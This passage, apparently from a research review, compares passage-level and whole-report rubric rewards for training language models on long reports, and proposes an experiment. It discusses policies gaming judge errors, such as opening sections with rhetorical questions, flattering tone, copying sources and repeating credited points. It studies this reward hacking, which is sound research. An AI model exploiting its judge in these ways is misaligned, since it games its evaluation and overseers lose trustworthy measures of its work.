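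Another approach is to repair the rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes answers that meet every criterion but contain a serious fault, and another revises the rubric to catch the fault. For example, a rubric whose only criterion is naming the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. The revised rubric also covers the location. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics got the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. The method addresses the missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but only for faults that the attacking model produces. A policy may develop others over hundreds of training steps.

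Dropout would need some adjustment for step rewards. The medical rubrics had about 30 criteria on average, and Yang, Guo and colleagues always kept at least three. SH-PRM's rubric for a section has only three, so there would be nothing to leave out. Trainers would first have to write longer rubrics for each section.

### Why scoring by passage could make exploitation worse

Scoring each section separately helps a policy learn what makes a section good, but it should also help the policy learn to exploit the judge's errors just as quickly. Suppose the judge gives half a point too much to any section that opens with a rhetorical question. If the section scores are independent, a policy trained on them needs about a sixth as many samples to learn this trick as one trained on a single score for each six-section report.

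On the 2022 curve, this would move the policy away from its starting point faster without changing where the peak lies, as long as the scorer is equally accurate. Trainers who are used to whole-text rewards could therefore pass the peak sooner than they expect. The difference matters less for tricks that run through the whole report, such as a flattering tone, because these also clearly raise the total score.

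A judge that scores one passage at a time also has less context, so rubrics that mostly reward including particular points could do more damage. If every section earns credit for explaining why the lights matter to residents, a six-section report will explain it six times unless the judge penalises repetition.

A little evidence from short answers suggests that finer rewards do not prevent the known trick of copying from sources. In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B copied slightly more with sentence rewards than with whole-answer rewards, though it also made fewer errors.

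### Why it could make exploitation harder

A judge is more likely to notice a fault in a short text. Huang and colleagues showed that GPT-4o became worse at finding planted errors as responses grew longer, so weak passages are more likely to go unpenalised in a whole report. With short passages, a trainer could also require the judge to quote the exact words that satisfy each criterion, which should reduce how often it credits points the text doesn't make. This is possible with whole reports too, but checking the quotations takes longer.

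Passage scores also make the scorer's mistakes easier for people to find. If the gold judge and the training judge disagree about section 4, someone can read that section in a few minutes and see why. If each judge gives only one score for the whole report, the cause of a disagreement could be anywhere in it.

The policies exploited rubrics that were already narrow, with dozens of separate criteria for some questions, so asking narrower questions is a weaker argument for scoring by passage than it first appears. If passage scores are more robust, the shorter text is a more likely reason than the narrower question.

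So scoring passages lets the model learn to exploit the judge's errors faster, but it may also reduce the number of errors. Which effect is larger probably depends on what is being scored. A judge with the sources at hand can check factual claims more accurately in a passage than in a long report, and that gain could well outweigh the faster exploitation. When the judge scores the quality of an argument, a single passage leaves out context it needs, so it could make more errors and the model could exploit them faster.

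### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have tracked the gap between proxy and gold scores while a model trained on passage-level rewards for long texts. The closest is SH-PRM, for which Xu and colleagues plotted a quality score that rose steadily during training. They used the same Gemini judge for training and evaluation, so the plot cannot show whether over-optimisation occurred. A second judge and human readers assessed only the finished models.

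The second judge's scores allow a rough comparison of the finished Qwen3-8B models, but they don't settle whether section scores make exploitation worse. The two judges' estimates of the gain over the untrained model differ by 3.87 points for section scores and by 2.87 for whole-report scores, which would suggest that they do. But the second judge confirmed 37 per cent of the gain from section scores and only 27 per cent of the gain from whole-report scores, which would suggest the opposite. The two judges may also use the scale differently, and the second is not clearly the better one.

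A proper test would train two policies from the same starting model, with the same judge and rubric, one on whole-report scores and the other on section scores. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family, working without the rubric, would compare complete reports from each policy with the starting model's. Plotting this judge's preferences against each policy's distance from the starting model would show which reward leads to the higher peak, and plotting them against the number of samples would show which peaks after fewer samples. Human readers would need to check only a few points on each curve, mainly around the peak and well past it.
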